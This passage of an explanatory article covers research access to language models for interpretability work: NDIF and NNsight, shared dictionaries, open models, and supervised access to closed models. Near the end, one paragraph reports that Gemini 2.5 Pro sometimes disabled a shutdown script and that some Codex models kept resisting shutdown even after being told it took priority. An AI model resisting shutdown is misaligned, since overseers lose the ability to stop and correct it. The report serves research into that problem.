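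NNsight sends this graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The service runs the experiment during the model's normal computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and the model then completed "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie". The researcher changes one setting to run the same experiment on NDIF instead of a local computer. The main restriction is that the graph cannot contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use a late activation to change an earlier one it depends on.

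Five groups running separate copies of Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 55 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but on NDIF they could share one copy on 11. They would have less control over the equipment, because NDIF's operators decide which models to host and users have to share computing time.

NDIF is better suited to patching than to training dictionaries. NNsight can run training on the server, but training a full suite of dictionaries requires billions of activations and would occupy shared machines for a long time.

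### Dictionaries and models from outside companies

Universities and non-profits can train dictionaries for the models and layers that academics want to study, as Fudan University did with Llama Scope. Smaller groups can save money by computing activations as they need them, as EleutherAI's training library does, instead of storing them. Lindsey and colleagues report that storing activations from one billion tokens at every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

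This prevents the library from shuffling the activations, which researchers normally do before training. The joint review found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but had little effect on the final dictionary. However, most of this open-source work involves models with only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and the groups still depend on companies for most of the models.

Fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo reduce this dependence further, because academics could in principle retrain them. But these models are much less capable than frontier systems, and training them also requires expensive computing power, which a company provided for Pythia.

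### Supervised access to closed models

None of these measures lets academics look inside a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for "structured access", in which a company would let approved researchers run more detailed experiments than its ordinary service allows. With a design like NDIF's, the researcher could send an intervention graph to the company, which would run it on its own machines and return agreed measurements without handing over the weights.

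Such access could also help companies study each other's models. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script because its instructions conflicted. It always complied once told that shutdown took priority. Palisade, an outside research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after this instruction. DeepMind could only guess why, because it had no access to the Codex models' internals.

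Supervised access to a company's frontier model would let academics test directly whether a circuit found in an open model also exists there. But the company would choose who got access and which experiments to allow. It might withhold activations that reveal how the model works or help a competitor copy it, and might ask to review results before publication. If it later shut the model down, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment.
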